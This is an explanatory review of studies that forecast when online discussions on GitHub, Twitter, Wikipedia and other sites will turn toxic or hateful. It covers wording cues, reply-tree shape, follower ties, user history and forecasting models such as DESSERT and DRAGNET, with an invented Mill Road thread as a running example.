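Turning points are more argumentative than the comments around them. Their differences from ordinary comments are all statistically significant but small, with values of *Cramér's V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, between 0.05 and 0.13. For example, about 28% of the comments that contained a second-person word were turning points, compared with 16% of those that didn't. All these threads ended badly, so the comparison helps to find the comment where such a thread turned, but it doesn't show which threads will end badly.

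#### Frustration before insults

Most of the threads already had labels for the tone of each uncivil comment. At turning points, 43% of comments expressed bitter frustration ("what kind of support is that"), 23% impatience, 10% mockery and 6% insults. Among the first toxic comments, insults rose to 25%, while frustration fell to 25% and impatience to 9%.

The order makes sense, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers used the tone labels to help choose turning points, so a frustrated comment was more likely to be chosen. A plain insult would usually have counted as the first toxic comment, so there were few insults to find earlier in a thread. The researchers also marked turning points only in threads they knew had become toxic, so their results don't show how often someone on GitHub gets frustrated and nothing bad follows, which matters more to a moderator.

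The quarrels mostly began over ordinary problems. Software that failed or gave error messages set off 23% of the threads, technical disagreements 20%, and misunderstandings 17%.

#### Hours, days or weeks

In a typical thread, the first turning point was the fourth comment and the first toxic comment was the eighth. The median gap between them was 3 comments, but the average was 6 because the gap was much longer in a few threads.

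In 46% of the threads, the toxic comment came within 8 hours of the first turning point, and in 64% it came within 24 hours. A maintainer who checks a project once a day would miss the chance to step in on many of them. But in just over a quarter of the threads, the toxic comment came more than 7 days later. A Wikipedia discussion that has been quiet for two or three days is probably over, but a bug on GitHub can stay unfixed for months, and somebody may come back angrier each time they run into it.

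### Why each sign is weak on its own

Each of these signs also has an ordinary use. People ask "why" because they want to know, and write "you" because they are talking to someone. In an earlier paper, *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025), Imran and colleagues found at least one second-person word in 97% of toxic threads and 88% of non-toxic ones. Toxic threads are also rare. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) counted 946 among 124,757 GitHub conversations, or about 8 in 1,000. At these rates, a rule that flagged every thread containing a second-person word would catch nearly all of the 8 toxic threads in every 1,000, but it would also flag about 870 harmless ones.

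The larger count is also a reason to be cautious about small samples. In the earlier GitHub paper, toxic threads had a median of 11 comments and non-toxic threads had 6, so thread length looked like a useful warning sign. In the larger sample, the medians were 4 and 3.

A sign's meaning also depends on the words around it. Kim and colleagues divided tense moments on ChangeMyView, when a forecaster would normally raise an alarm, by whether their system predicted that the tension would ease. When it did not, the next reply was more likely to contain phrases like "people like you", "you sound like" or "why don't you". When it did, typical phrases were "would argue that", "use the word" and "even if you". Counting second-person words would treat "people like you" and "even if you" as the same sign, although the first is used to judge a person and the second to test an argument. Language models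 that label comments also tend to mistake "you" for hostility.

How the wording changes during a conversation also matters. *I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) studied 7,425 disputes between Wikipedia editors and tried to predict which ones the editors would take to a volunteer mediator. A dispute that starts politely and ends rudely can have the same average politeness as one that goes the other way. Predictions improved when the researchers included the slope of each sign over the conversation as well as its average. They also found that the balance between hedging and certainty mattered, so more hedging is not always better. However, asking for mediation is not the same as attacking someone, and it is only a rough sign that a discussion failed. When the researchers read 35 disputes, their view of whether the disagreement was constructive matched the label based on mediation requests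 in 25.

Combining many weak signs works better than relying on any one of them. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognise the overall style of someone willing to engage with an opposing view. Wikipedia editors who wrote in that style received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. But the outcome also depends on how people respond. Zhang and colleagues read the conversations that their model and the volunteers had misjudged, and found some that looked headed for an attack until somebody stayed calm or made amends.

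### Marking the signs on Mill Road

Ana's root post opens with a direct question, "Why did the council take out the parking on Mill Road?", followed by a negation, "Nobody asked for a bike lane." It has no greeting, thanks or hedge. Ben's reply, "There was a consultation in March. Did you read it?", contests a fact, contains "you" and has no sentence starting with "I" or "we". A model like the 2018 one, which uses only these two comments, would probably predict that an attack was more likely than not, and the prediction would be correct here.

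Ana's next comment, "You call that a consultation? Forty people filled it in," adds the opening "You" and exasperation. Imran and colleagues would probably mark it as a turning point. Ben's insult follows immediately, sooner than in most of the GitHub threads.

Suppose Ana had written, "What happened to the parking on Mill Road? I can't find it," and Ben had answered, "Did you see the notice? You can still park behind the library." This exchange also has a direct question, a negation and no greeting, and Ben uses "you" twice, once to start a sentence. By these measures it looks slightly worse than the original exchange, even though Ben is being helpful.

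Ana could also have made her complaint more gently: "Hi all, I think the council may have rushed the bike lane." The greeting and hedges would lower the estimated risk. She would still oppose the bike lane, and Ben could still call her lazy.

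## Warning signs in the reply tree and in who knows whom

The wording of the Mill Road thread doesn't show whether Ana and Ben are friends or strangers, or how many people are involved in the argument. Saveski and colleagues tested how well such facts predict toxicity on Twitter, mostly without using the words of the tweets.

### 1.18 million Twitter conversations

The study covers two sets of conversations. The news set has 510,000 from May 2018 to May 2019, each starting with a tweet by or mentioning *The New York Times*, CNN, *The Wall Street Journal*, Fox News or Breitbart. The midterms set has about 677,000, each starting with a tweet by or mentioning one of 1,430 candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. Every day, the researchers downloaded the follower lists of everyone who had just posted, so they knew who followed whom at the time.

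They labelled the tweets with Perspective after checking it against crowd workers. Three workers marked each of 3,000 randomly chosen tweets as toxic or not, and agreed only loosely (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.32). The researchers used 600 of these tweets to choose a cut-off of 0.531, which balanced precision against recall, and the other 2,400 to test it. Perspective matched the majority of the workers on 82% of the test tweets, with an F1 of 63%. Where all three workers agreed, it matched them on 91%. Stricter cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 led to the same patterns.

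### Strangers and followers

The researchers first looked at pairs of people, using 9.2 million replies in the news set and 8 million in the midterms set. In the news set, the chance of a toxic reply was 0.30 after a toxic tweet and 0.18 after a non-toxic one. In the midterms set, the chances were 0.27 and 0.16. After either kind of tweet, a toxic reply was less likely when the two people had some connection. The table gives the figures for the news set. A shared contact is an account that both people follow.

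| | Reply to a toxic tweet is toxic | Reply to a non-toxic tweet is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follows the other | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Only the replier follows the poster | 0.22–0.24 | 0.16 |
| Only the poster follows the replier | 0.22–0.24 | 0.10 |
| They follow each other | 0.22–0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 shared contact | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 100 shared contacts | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The figures for strangers nearly match the overall figures, which suggests that most of these exchanges were between strangers. A connection between users is a reassuring sign, but a forecaster on a site like Twitter would seldom see one.

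After a non-toxic tweet, a toxic reply was more likely when the poster had many more followers than the replier, but no less likely when the replier had many more followers. After a toxic tweet, the gap in followers made a difference in the midterms set but not in the news set.

Whole conversations followed the same pattern as pairs. The researchers built a *follow graph* for each conversation, linking two participants if either followed the other. Conversations were less toxic when the graph was dense, with a large share of the possible links present. They were more toxic when the participants fell into many clusters with no links between them.

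Saveski and colleagues suspect that people behave better when acquaintances may be watching. Another possible explanation is that people mostly follow those they agree with, and so have less to fight about. The data can't separate the two. A website that showed people which contacts they share with a stranger might make them more polite if the first explanation is right, but would do very little if the second is.

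### Bigger, wider and deeper threads

In both sets, threads with more tweets had a larger share of toxic tweets. Wider threads and deeper threads were also more toxic. *Depth* is the number of steps from the root to the furthest reply, and *width* is the largest number of tweets at any one level.

Width adds almost no information beyond size, because their correlation is 0.97. Depth is more distinct, with a correlation of about 0.5. Size is a sign of trouble but not necessarily a cause, since a fight can attract people, and a divisive news story can attract both people and fights. The depth result compares whole threads, so it doesn't mean that people get ruder further down, and Yue's human labels show no such rise on news sites.

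*Online conversations* (2024), a University of Illinois thesis that reanalysed the same threads, concluded that most of them have no conversational structure. In a typical thread under a Fox News or CNN headline, people may mostly be reacting to the headline rather than talking to each other as Ana and Ben do.

#### The Wiener index

To tell a crowd from an exchange, the researchers used the *Wiener index*, the average distance between two comments in the tree. The chemist Harry Wiener devised it in 1947 to describe the shapes of molecules. For a tree *T* with *n* comments, it is

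*w*(*T*) = (1 / *n*(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ *dᵢⱼ*

where *dᵢⱼ* is the number of steps between comments *i* and *j*.

Five comments make ten pairs. If four people all reply to the root, the four pairs that include the root are one step apart, and the other six are two steps apart. The index, which is the average distance between pairs, is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) ÷ 10 = 1.6. If the five comments form a single chain, four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart, and one is four steps apart, so the index is (4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 10 = 2.0.

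The index does not depend on which comment is the root. If Carla answers Ana's complaint on Mill Road, the thread has two branches, but its index is 2.0, the same as for a chain of five comments, because her comment lengthens the chain at the other end.

Only a large thread can have a high index. In a thread of *n* comments, the index is highest when the replies form a single chain, where it equals (*n* + 1)/3. It is lowest when everyone answers the root, where it equals 2(*n* − 1)/*n* and stays below 2 however many people reply. With a hundred comments, these values are 33.7 and 1.98.

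This is why the link between the index and toxicity changes once size is held fixed. Across all news threads, those with a higher index were more toxic. When Saveski and colleagues split the threads into five groups by size, toxicity did not vary with the index among small threads, and it fell as the index rose among large ones. In the midterms set, toxicity varied little with the index overall, but it fell as the index rose in every size group.

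Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose threads of five comments are always 15% toxic, while threads of fifty are 25% toxic if everyone replies to the root and 20% toxic if people talk back and forth. Threads with an index of 2 or less are then a mix of small threads and large shallow ones. If nine in ten are small, their average is 16%. Threads with a high index are all large, and their average is 20%. Among the large threads, toxicity drops from 25% to 20% as the index rises, but across all threads it appears to rise with the index, partly because threads with a high index are larger.

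If two threads each have a hundred comments, the one where everybody has replied once, to the headline, is probably more toxic. People who come back to answer each other may be more interested in the discussion, though the study didn't test this.

### A forecast from the first ten replies

Those patterns describe finished conversations. To test whether they help early on, the researchers gave a model only the first part of each conversation, starting with the first ten replies, and had it predict how toxic the rest would be.

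Conversations with many toxic tweets early on tend to stay toxic, so a model could do well just by counting those tweets. To prevent this, the researchers grouped conversations by the number of toxic tweets in the part the model saw. If four of the first ten tweets were toxic, for example, the model had to predict whether the rest of the conversation would be more or less toxic than the median for conversations that also had four. Half the conversations in each group were above the median, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

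The model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. With structural information alone, it was right 61.6% of the time on the news set and 59.9% on the midterms set. In the news set, the most useful information was who had replied to whom and how many contacts the participants shared, ahead of the speed of the replies and the order in which people arrived.

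Structure alone predicted better than Perspective's toxicity scores for the early tweets, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The full model was right 61% to 64% of the time on news, depending on how many replies it was given. However, its only information about wording was a summary of the toxicity scores, which left out hedges, greetings and direct questions, so the test may understate what wording can add.

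#### Why seeing more replies didn't help

The model did worse after seeing a hundred replies than after seeing ten, especially on news, even though more replies should help. Saveski and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they used only conversations at least twice as long as the part the model saw, which cut the number of news conversations from 149,000 to 36,000 and left the model less data to learn from. Second, the task got harder. A hundred replies can contain many more possible counts of toxic tweets than ten can, so the model had to make finer distinctions between threads that had started in nearly the same way.

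Both reasons come from the design of the test, so the result doesn't show that later replies are uninformative. Testing the same long threads at ten, fifty and a hundred replies would have been a more direct way to check. The length rule also limits which conversations the 61.6% applies to. Even the 149,000 conversations are only 29% of the news set, and most of the others were presumably too short.

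#### How much the shape matters when toxicity counts too

Holding early toxicity constant helps isolate the effect of structure, but moderators can use early toxicity too. *A Topology-Based Approach for Predicting Toxic Outcomes on Twitter and YouTube* (Etta, Cinelli and colleagues, 2024) used 257,000 Italian conversations about football and the 2022 election to predict whether the next comment would be toxic. Its models used the share of toxic comments so far as well as the tree's depth, width and Wiener index. When the researchers scrambled the share of toxic comments, F1 fell by an average of 22%. Scrambling the next most useful measure, the distance of toxic comments from the root, lowered F1 by 2%. The shape of the tree is probably most useful before any toxic comments appear.

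Another early sign is a toxic first reply to the first toxic tweet in a conversation. According to *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022), Twitter conversations with such a reply became more toxic on average. But only a small number of conversations had one, so relying on this sign would miss most cases.

Newer systems learn directly from the connections. *DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to link conversations that share participants, but it detects toxic conversations rather than forecasting them.

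### Predicting one person's next reply

If Twitter could estimate which branches of a reply tree would provoke a particular reader, it could show that reader the calmer ones first. Saveski and colleagues therefore also tried to predict whether a given person's next reply would be toxic.

The researchers gave the model two replies from the same conversation, one toxic and one not, and had it pick the toxic one. This pairing controls for topic, much as it did on Wikipedia. The model was right on 71.2% of the 96,520 news pairs and 73.7% of the midterms pairs. These scores are much higher than the 61.6% for whole threads, but the test was easier in some ways. It included only clear cases, where Perspective's score was below 0.25 or above 0.75. Also, 71% on pairs corresponds to only about 65% on single replies, under the same assumption as for the Wikipedia pairs.

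Without the counts of earlier toxic replies, accuracy on news was still 68.0%. The researchers describe this as the result for structure, but the model's inputs still included whether the tweet being answered was toxic and how often the two people had been toxic to each other before. Facts about the relationship between the replier and the person they were answering, including these two, gave 63.3% by themselves. The reply's position in the tree gave 53.0% and the replier's follower numbers 51.9%, which is barely better than guessing.

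### How fast threads grow

Half of the conversations in the news set that reached ten replies did so within 5 minutes, and half of those that reached a hundred did so within 30 minutes. The candidates' threads were slower, with a median of an hour to reach ten replies and 130 minutes to reach a hundred. A forecast made after ten replies would therefore usually arrive within minutes under a news story, and a moderator who checks the site once an hour could not act on it before dozens more people had joined in.

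On other platforms, hostility can be predicted further ahead. *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram* used over 30,000 human-labelled comments from more than 1,100 posts. It predicted whether a hostile comment would appear ten or more hours later with an *AUC* of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

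The speed of replies may be a warning sign. *Forecasting "Neg Storms"* (Akter, Singh and Atrey, 2025) used the first ten comments of a thread to predict concentrated bursts of toxicity. The timing of those comments predicted the bursts better than their toxicity did, and using both gave an AUC of about 0.80. But Saveski and colleagues found that speed was one of the weaker signs.

The difference probably comes from the outcome each team chose. Saveski and colleagues predicted the *share* of tweets that would be toxic. Akter and colleagues predicted a severity score, which takes the later stretch of the thread with the worst burst and computes

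(toxic comments per second in that stretch − toxic comments per second in the first ten comments) × (one day ÷ length of the stretch)^0.6

The last factor gives short bursts more weight. Suppose one in ten comments is toxic in each of two threads, but one thread gets 200 comments an hour and the other gets 20. The busy thread has 20 toxic comments an hour and the quiet one has 2, so the busy one scores much higher. Early speed tends to predict later speed, so timing would predict the score quite well even if the share of toxic comments were no higher in fast threads than in slow ones.

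The score is still a reasonable choice, because someone who receives 20 insults in an hour is worse off than someone who receives 2, whatever percentage of the replies are insults. But the result is weak evidence that quick replies are a sign of hostility. The dataset was also small, with 1,969 Instagram threads and 199 Reddit threads. The model had no information about the commenters. Bump (2026) reports in *UAlbany, Rutgers Researchers Develop Early-Warning Model to Predict Toxic Social Media Storms* that Akter suggested future research look at their followers and post history.

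### Chains of mentions on GitHub

GitHub shows a discussion as one flat list, so there is no reply tree to measure. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used mentions instead. Whenever one person mentioned another by @username, the researchers drew a link from the first person to the second. They then measured the longest chain of links in each discussion.

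| Longest chain of mentions | Discussions | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86,179 | 0.71% |
| 1 | 31,478 | 0.77% |
| 2 | 5,827 | 1.05% |
| 3 | 1,016 | 2.46% |
| 4 or more | 257 | 3.11% |

The rate more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but the bottom row includes only 8 toxic discussions, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 6%. A moderator who watched only discussions with long chains would miss most of the toxic ones, because 90% of them had a chain of 0 or 1.

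The table also doesn't hold the size of the discussion fixed. A chain of four mentions needs at least five people, so long chains occur in busier discussions, and size may confuse the comparison as it may with the Wiener index. The number of comments alone was only a weak sign here, though. A quarter of toxic discussions had 8 or more comments, while a quarter of the others had 5 or more.

The GitHub data also contain a rough measure of who knows whom, since GitHub records whether each commenter is connected to the project. Outsiders wrote 44% of all comments but 58% of those in toxic discussions. Toxicity was rarest, at 0.21%, when people connected to the project wrote every comment, and most common, at 1.12%, when they wrote between 40% and 60%. The rate was 0.95% in discussions that were mostly among outsiders. Toxicity therefore seems most common when the two groups mix, which fits the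 finding that strangers are ruder to each other on Twitter. But GitHub's outsiders also have more reason to complain, because their software has often broken.

### A person's history or the situation

A forecaster should look up each commenter's record if a few habitual offenders write most abuse, but watch the discussion if ordinary people write it when a discussion turns hostile. In the Twitter news set, 59% of users never posted a toxic tweet. Among those who did, users with a moderate number of toxic tweets together posted more of them than the few with very many.

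The best evidence that the situation matters comes from an experiment by Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*. They paid 667 people to take a five-minute quiz and then comment on a news article. Half got an easy quiz. The other half got a hard one, averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 15, and learned that they had done worse than average. The article argued that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders. The first three comments under it were either harmless or "troll" comments, such as one calling Clinton a "soon-to-be felon". Two experts, who did not know which version each person had seen, then judged the 791 resulting comments. They counted a comment as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or designed to make people angry, a broader category than toxicity.

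| Share of comments that were trolling | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments first | 35% | 49% |
| Troll comments first | 47% | 68% |

Because the researchers chose what each participant saw, the differences between groups are unlikely to reflect the kinds of people in them. A bad mood and a bad example each made trolling more common, and together they nearly doubled it. The trolling rates are much higher than on a real news site, partly because everyone had to comment. The experiment also used only one article, on a divisive subject.

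Cheng and colleagues then analysed 16.5 million comments from CNN's website, using readers' reports of abuse ("flags") as labels. People with no earlier flags wrote 26% of the flagged comments. When a newcomer wrote the fifth comment in a reply thread, it was flagged 2% of the time if none of the first four had been, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had.

The researchers also tried to predict which comments would be flagged. Information about the previous comments in the discussion gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the writer's whole record of flags. Combining all the information gave 0.78. The most useful single predictor was whether the comment just before had been flagged. For people with no previous flags, the AUC was 0.70, but it fell below 0.56 without information about the discussion.

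This comparison probably somewhat understates the predictive value of a user's history, because Cheng and colleagues had removed users whom CNN had banned, and their records would have been the most informative. The flags may also overstate the predictive value of the situation, since a reader who reports one comment may well report the ones around it. In a check of 500 comments against expert judgement, the flags had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.94. On the usual definitions, this precision means that about a third of the flagged comments were not trolling, although Cheng and colleagues interpret the result as meaning that almost all of them were.

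Later work on Reddit also suggests that most toxic accounts offend only occasionally. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, followed 929,000 accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. They classed 71% of these accounts as occasional abusers and only 4.3% as serial ones. About 93% of the people who received toxic replies had one-off encounters, rarely with anyone they had dealt with before. The 929,000 accounts also wrote a third of all the comments in the data, so banning all of them would have removed much of the site's activity.

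*Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022), a study of 79,800 conversations, found that people who received toxic replies were more likely than other participants to reply toxically themselves. The person who posted the root tweet was also more likely to do so, even when the toxicity was aimed at someone else. In the Mill Road example, Ana would therefore be the person to watch after Ben's insult, regardless of her past behavior.

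A person's record is still useful, partly because it helps to interpret borderline comments. Kumar and colleagues read samples of comments that scored at least 0.8 for severe toxicity on Perspective. Of these, 72% really were toxic when the account had posted something severely toxic at another time, compared with 29% when it had not. A forecaster that uses the writer's history would therefore misjudge fewer of the comments already in the thread, even if the thread itself is a better predictor of what comes next.

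### Which results rest on automatic labels

Perspective supplied the labels for the Twitter results from Saveski and colleagues, the Italian study and the Reddit accounts. Another automatic classifier labelled the comments in the study of toxic bursts. On GitHub, a small language model labelled all 124,757 discussions, and people reviewed the 1.5% that looked most doubtful. They changed 169 labels, and found 11 errors when they checked 5,000 of the rest. The Instagram comments and the quiz experiment have only human labels.

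Automatic labels could exaggerate how much toxicity spreads from tweets to their replies. Perspective scores each tweet separately, but a tweet and its reply often share a subject and vocabulary, so it might wrongly flag both in a thread about a racist attack. But in Yue's crowd-labeled data, toxic comments also draw more toxic replies, and by a wider margin than on Twitter, so the link is real, though its size is uncertain.

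The findings about followers and shared contacts are harder to check. The crowd workers labelled 3,000 separate tweets, not tweets paired with their replies, so Saveski and colleagues could not use human labels to compare friends with strangers. If Perspective's scores are systematically wrong here, it may be because it flags friends who insult each other in fun. The real difference between friends and strangers would then be larger than the one in the data.

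## Predicting how hateful the replies to a post will become

In *Would your tweet invoke hate on the fly*, Dahiya and colleagues studied about 4,500 tweets and all their replies, and found no significant correlation between the hatefulness of a tweet and that of its replies. Chakraborty, who worked on the study, and Masud later described the data as about 1,500 threads with an average length of 200, perhaps leaving out short threads because they are of little use for forecasting.

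With that many threads, even a correlation of about 0.05 would have been statistically significant, so any straight-line relationship must be very weak, at least on the controversial topics the researchers chose. They also found many harmless tweets whose threads gradually turned hateful.

A newer study, *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025), found a weak link where Dahiya and colleagues found none. The researchers sampled up to ten direct replies to each post to identify which posts attracted toxicity. The table shows their results per 100 posts.

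| | Attracts toxic replies | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic post | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Non-toxic post | 47 | 45 | 92 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Three quarters of the toxic posts attracted toxicity, compared with about half of the others. But a moderator who watched only the toxic posts would see just 6 of the 53 posts that attracted toxicity. The rank correlation between a post's predicted and actual attracted toxicity was 0.26 when the researchers based the prediction on the post's own toxicity. The share of posts that attracted toxicity, 53%, depends on where the researchers set the threshold, although the two groups remained distinct when they moved it.

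The first replies to a post may predict later hate better than the post itself does. Dahiya and colleagues therefore introduced the task of using a post and a few of its early replies to forecast how hateful the later replies will be.

### Scoring a single reply

The forecast needs a number for each reply, and the researchers used hate intensity. It is a weighted sum of two scores:

hate intensity = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *l*

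Here *p* is a hate speech classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is hateful. The other score, *l*, comes from Hatebase, a list of hateful words that people have scored by hand. The weight *w* sets how much the classifier counts. With a weight of 0.6, a reply that gets 0.8 from the classifier and 0.1 from the word list has a hate intensity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

With this weight, a threat in ordinary words can't score above 0.6, however sure the classifier is, because the word list adds nothing to its score. A reply that quotes a slur to condemn it might get 0.1 from the classifier and 0.9 from the list, for a weighted total of 0.42, which is not far below the threat's maximum.

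"Intensity" is also an imprecise name for the first part of the formula because a classifier's probability, like a Perspective score, doesn't measure severity. A mild but unmistakable slur may get 0.99, while a frightening threat with an ambiguous target may get only 0.6.

### Turning a thread into a curve

Scores vary too much from one reply to the next to forecast individually, so the researchers add up the scores in a window of ten replies. Suppose eight of the first ten replies score 0.05 and two score 0.52. The total is 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.52 = 1.44, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the window then moves on by one reply, dropping one that scores 0.05 and adding one that scores 0.52, the total rises to 1.91. Repeating this down the thread produces a time series that shows hatefulness rising and falling as replies arrive. A thread of 200 replies gives 191 totals if the window moves one reply at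 a time.

Summing hate scores over overlapping windows of replies smooths the curve, but it also makes short-range forecasts look better than they are. Two neighbouring windows that share nine of their ten replies will have similar totals, with a correlation of about 0.9 even if the replies were unrelated to each other. A forecaster could therefore do well on the next window just by repeating the current total. A more useful test is to forecast far enough ahead that the window contains none of the replies the forecaster has already seen.

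### Dahiya and colleagues' model

The curves in the data had very different shapes, and seven existing forecasting models did badly on them. Dahiya and colleagues built their own, DESSERT, which is a *state-space model*. Such a model assumes that the scores we can measure come from a hidden state that we can't, much as a thermometer reading comes from the actual temperature plus some error. For a thread, the hidden state might be something like how heated the argument is. Two equations describe it:

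*zₜ* = *f*(*zₜ₋₁*) + noise

*hₜ* = *g*(*zₜ*) + noise

The model describes how the hidden state *z* changes from one window to the next and how *z* produces each window's hate intensity *h*. It forecasts the next window's total hate intensity, compares the forecast with the actual total, and corrects its estimate of *z* before forecasting again.

Engineers who use older models of this kind to track aircraft, for example, write down *f* and *g* in advance because they know how aircraft move. No one knows the equations for how a quarrel develops, so DESSERT learns both functions from data with neural networks, which also lets them take more complicated shapes than a simple formula would. Because the equations include noise, the model can also give a range with its forecast. Readers can then distinguish a forecast of 4 that might be off by half a point from a much less useful one that might be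 off by 3.

DESSERT's forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual scores, compared with 0.557 for ForGAN, the best existing model, according to the review of earlier work in *Will I Get Hate Speech?* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each model accounted for, about 45% for DESSERT and 31% for ForGAN. DESSERT still did better when the researchers changed the classifier behind the scores, the length of the threads or the kind of root tweet, such as fake news or ordinary posts.

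### DRAGNET and DRAGNET++

The same group's next model, DRAGNET, is designed to handle the variety of shapes. Suppose half of all threads start with a window total of 2 and climb to 6, while the other half stay at 2. A model trained to minimize average squared error will forecast 4 for every thread and be off by 2 each time. Classifying each thread by its shape first would reduce this error.

DRAGNET starts by computing the hate intensity curve for a thread's first 25 replies, which consists of 16 totals if the window moves one reply at a time. An *encoder*, a neural network that compresses its input, then turns the curve into a list of numbers that summarise its shape.

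In the second step, DRAGNET sorts past threads, whose full curves are known, into clusters with similar curves. The clustering is *soft*, meaning a thread can belong partly to several clusters. DRAGNET then uses a new thread's opening to estimate how strongly the thread belongs to each cluster. This estimate serves as a *prior*, an expectation about the future based on similar cases.

In an invented example with three clusters, a new thread belongs 60% to threads that start calm and flare up later, 30% to threads that are hostile throughout, and 10% to threads that flare up and die down. If the typical totals twenty replies later are 5, 7 and 2, the weighted average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.3. Soft membership is useful because 25 replies are rarely enough to place a thread with certainty, and assigning it entirely to the wrong cluster would make the forecast inaccurate.

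Finally, a second neural network, the *decoder*, predicts the rest of the curve from the summary of the opening and the cluster memberships. It learns how to combine them, so it can do more than take the weighted average described above.

DRAGNET uses only scores, so it can't distinguish 25 strangers who each insult the root poster from two people who insult each other. DRAGNET++, introduced in the 2022 paper on the hate intensity of Twitter conversation threads, also uses the meaning of the replies and the shape of the reply tree.

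It does this with a *graph neural network*. Each reply starts as a list of numbers representing its text. In each round, the network updates each reply's numbers using those of its neighbours in the tree, meaning the comment it answers and any replies to it. On Mill Road, one round would mix Ana's retort ("You call that a consultation?") into the numbers for Ben's insult, a second would add Ben's earlier question, and a third would add Ana's original complaint. The network can then treat "You're lazy" differently depending on whether it follows a long exchange or comes without one. The decoder gets a summary of the whole tree, along with the early curve and the prior.

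### How good the curves are

On an extended version of the earlier Twitter data, DRAGNET's correlation with the actual scores was 9.4% higher than the best competing model's, and its typical error was 19% smaller. The researchers tested DRAGNET++ on three public Twitter datasets. Anti-Racism contains replies in discussions of racist remarks around US politics and Covid-19. Anti-Social covers antisocial behaviour in general, and Anti-Asian covers hostility towards Asian people. Both also date from the pandemic.

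DRAGNET++'s forecasts had correlations of 0.629, 0.599 and 0.641 with the actual curves on the three datasets, accounting for 36% to 41% of the variation. On one dataset, a simpler model's forecasts correlated better. The added complexity therefore doesn't reliably improve the forecasts, so it makes sense to try the simpler model first.

These figures are lower than DESSERT's 0.67, but the data and the test were different, so they don't show that DRAGNET++ is a worse model. Ollagnier lists the shortage of shared benchmarks among the field's main problems, along with scarce data and language that changes over time. Changing language is a particular worry for a model that relies on clusters of past threads, because clusters built from pandemic arguments may not include the shape that later arguments take.

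Correlation can also be high when every forecast is far too low. If the real totals are 4, 5 and 6 and a model forecasts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, although a moderator relying on the forecasts would have thought the thread was nearly harmless. The error measures matter more for anyone who wants to act once the curve passes a certain height.

### A forecast of what a classifier will say

A more serious concern is that the models learn to predict the output of a classifier and a word list, which together produce the "actual" curve. A correlation of 0.63 therefore measures agreement with those tools. Chakraborty and Masud acknowledge that existing hate speech classifiers can be biased against the communities they are meant to help, and that fixed word lists go out of date.

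Random classifier errors would make forecasting harder and understate the models' true skill, but errors that follow the topic can make forecasting easier. Suppose a classifier wrongly adds 0.3 to its probability whenever a reply names a certain religion. In a peaceful thread about that religion, where eight replies in ten name it, each window's total would be too high by 8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.44. The error would appear in the first 25 replies and continue to the end of the thread, and a model that forecast it would get credit for predicting hatred that nobody had expressed.

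DESSERT's robustness to a change of classifier suggests that the model can learn to imitate more than one scoring system, but it doesn't show that any of the scores are right. A more convincing test would have people rate how hateful a sample of later windows is and compare those ratings with the forecasts. The researchers could choose windows where the forecast differs from what the root post's topic would suggest, so that a model that had only learned the topic would do badly.

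### Whether 25 replies is too late

A forecast made after 25 replies could still spare people most of the abuse in a thread of 200, but in a thread of 40 it covers only the last 15 replies. A Twitter thread under a news story can pass 25 replies within half an hour, so the forecast may be out of date before a moderator reads it.

Most threads never reach 25 replies. In the Twitter data that Alharthi and colleagues used, tweets with at least one reply had an average of 1.4 direct replies. A system that waits for 25 would never assess the Mill Road thread, where the insult was the third reply. That is acceptable if the aim is to find large pile-ups, but evaluations should then check how much the forecast adds to what the first 25 replies already show. If those replies are full of slurs, a moderator can tell that the thread is in trouble without a neural network.

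Two simple comparisons would help answer this. One is with a rule that predicts the remaining replies will have the same average intensity as the first 25. The other is with the same model given only 5 or 10 replies, to show how much accuracy drops when the forecast is made earlier. Results for threads that were calm for their first 25 replies would be the most interesting, since a detector would miss them.

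### Forecasting before anyone replies

Alharthi and colleagues tried to avoid the delay altogether. They wanted to predict how many abusive replies a tweet would get for the person drafting it, who could then reword it or turn off notifications. They used about 107,000 tweets from 2,367 accounts, and every tweet had at least one reply. Perspective API supplied the labels, and 20% of the tweets had at least one abusive direct reply.

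Their best model, which averages many decision trees, had an *R²* of 0.89, meaning that it accounted for 89% of the variation in the number of abusive replies. This score doesn't show how well the model could predict abuse before a tweet is posted, because some of its inputs come from the replies. The most influential input was the number of names of people, places and organisations in the direct replies, followed by how positive or negative those replies were. Forty replies will usually contain more names than one reply, so the number of names also roughly indicates how many replies there were.

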